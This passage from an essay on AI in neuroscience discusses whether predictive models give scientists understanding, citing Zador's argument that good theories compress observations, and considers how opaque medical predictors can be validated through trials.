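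*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests that the feeling of understanding can mislead because it is hard to tell whether you have understood an explanation or merely read a fluent one. But the paper warns against assuming that AI always makes people overconfident. It cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own ability relied too little on AI advice. Explanations that show people where the model's reasoning differs from their own can also improve their judgement of themselves.

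Scientists might be better than students at noticing what they don't know. To find out, researchers could let neuroscientists use a predictor for a month and then ask them how well they understand fear memory. The neuroscientists would then predict the results of altered experiments without the predictor. A control group could spend the month reading papers.

Designers of such a test would have to specify which kind of understanding it measures. Yu (2026), replying to a paper by Shiffrin and colleagues, agrees that scientists mistake predictive success for explanatory insight, but objects to equating understanding with causal understanding. For instance, a biologist could know a lot about the cues that monarch butterflies use to navigate over thousands of miles, but very little about the energy needs that make the journey necessary.

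### Should people still try to explain?

Neuroscientists disagree about how much of this matters. In *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (The Transmitter, April 2026), Anthony Zador argues that AI is separating prediction from understanding, which used to come together. In the 1950s, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the electrical spike of a nerve cell with four variables. Their equations predicted the spike's shape and explained it by the quick flow of sodium into the cell and the slow flow of potassium out.

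Zador distinguishes theories from AI models by compression. A theory describes a large body of observations briefly enough for people to work through it in their heads. AI models don't need to be that short, so they can predict the brain without making it any easier to understand. Researchers then need further models to make sense of the first ones.

Zador wants compression mainly because it lets people use an idea beyond the problem it came from. Hubel and Wiesel's discovery of cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles led to a general account of how brains detect features, and inspired the networks now used in computer vision. The essay cites the orbit model that failed to learn Newton's law as evidence that prediction alone doesn't allow this, though later experiments weakened that example. But even if a network contained Newton's law somewhere in its parameters,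 an engineer who couldn't extract it would have no equation to use in designing a rocket.

AI might also produce the compressed theory. In *Teaching AI to build scientific models*, a November article by recipients of Anthropic's science grants, Macke, Gedon and Wahl (2026) set out a three-step programme for constraining, building and interpreting scientific models with AI. Such a system would give scientists a model of the phenomenon to examine, whereas BrainBench gives them a pair of scores. They would still have to test the model, since Schelling's was readable but at first explained no real city.

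This makes it seem less certain that AI will predict results and human experts will explain them, as Luo and colleagues foresaw in 2024. An AI system could do both. But scientists would understand more only if they could use its explanation themselves, for example to work out the result of an experiment that the explanation doesn't mention.

In applied work, it may not matter whether scientists can gain understanding from a predictor. If a model picks stimulation patterns that prevent seizures, patients benefit whether or not anyone knows why. Doctors likewise used aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works. Zador thinks the public would accept benefits without understanding. American spending on the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation is about 250 times the budget of the National Endowment for the Arts, and he doubts that taxpayers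 pay the difference because they find understanding beautiful.

Doctors did need evidence that aspirin relieved pain. A randomised trial can provide such evidence for the seizure model without an explanation, by comparing patients who receive the stimulation the model selects with patients who receive the usual kind. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that higher stakes call for both stronger outside validation of a model and more transparency, so a hospital should probably want more than a predictor's past record.

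A trial also covers only the conditions it was run under. The melanoma network was trained mainly on white skin and is unreliable on other skin tones. Conditions for the seizure model might change with a new electrode, younger patients or a drug that many patients have started taking. A team that treats the model purely as a tool has to run a new trial for each change or hope that it makes no difference, while a team that knows why the stimulation works has some idea which changes are likely to matter.
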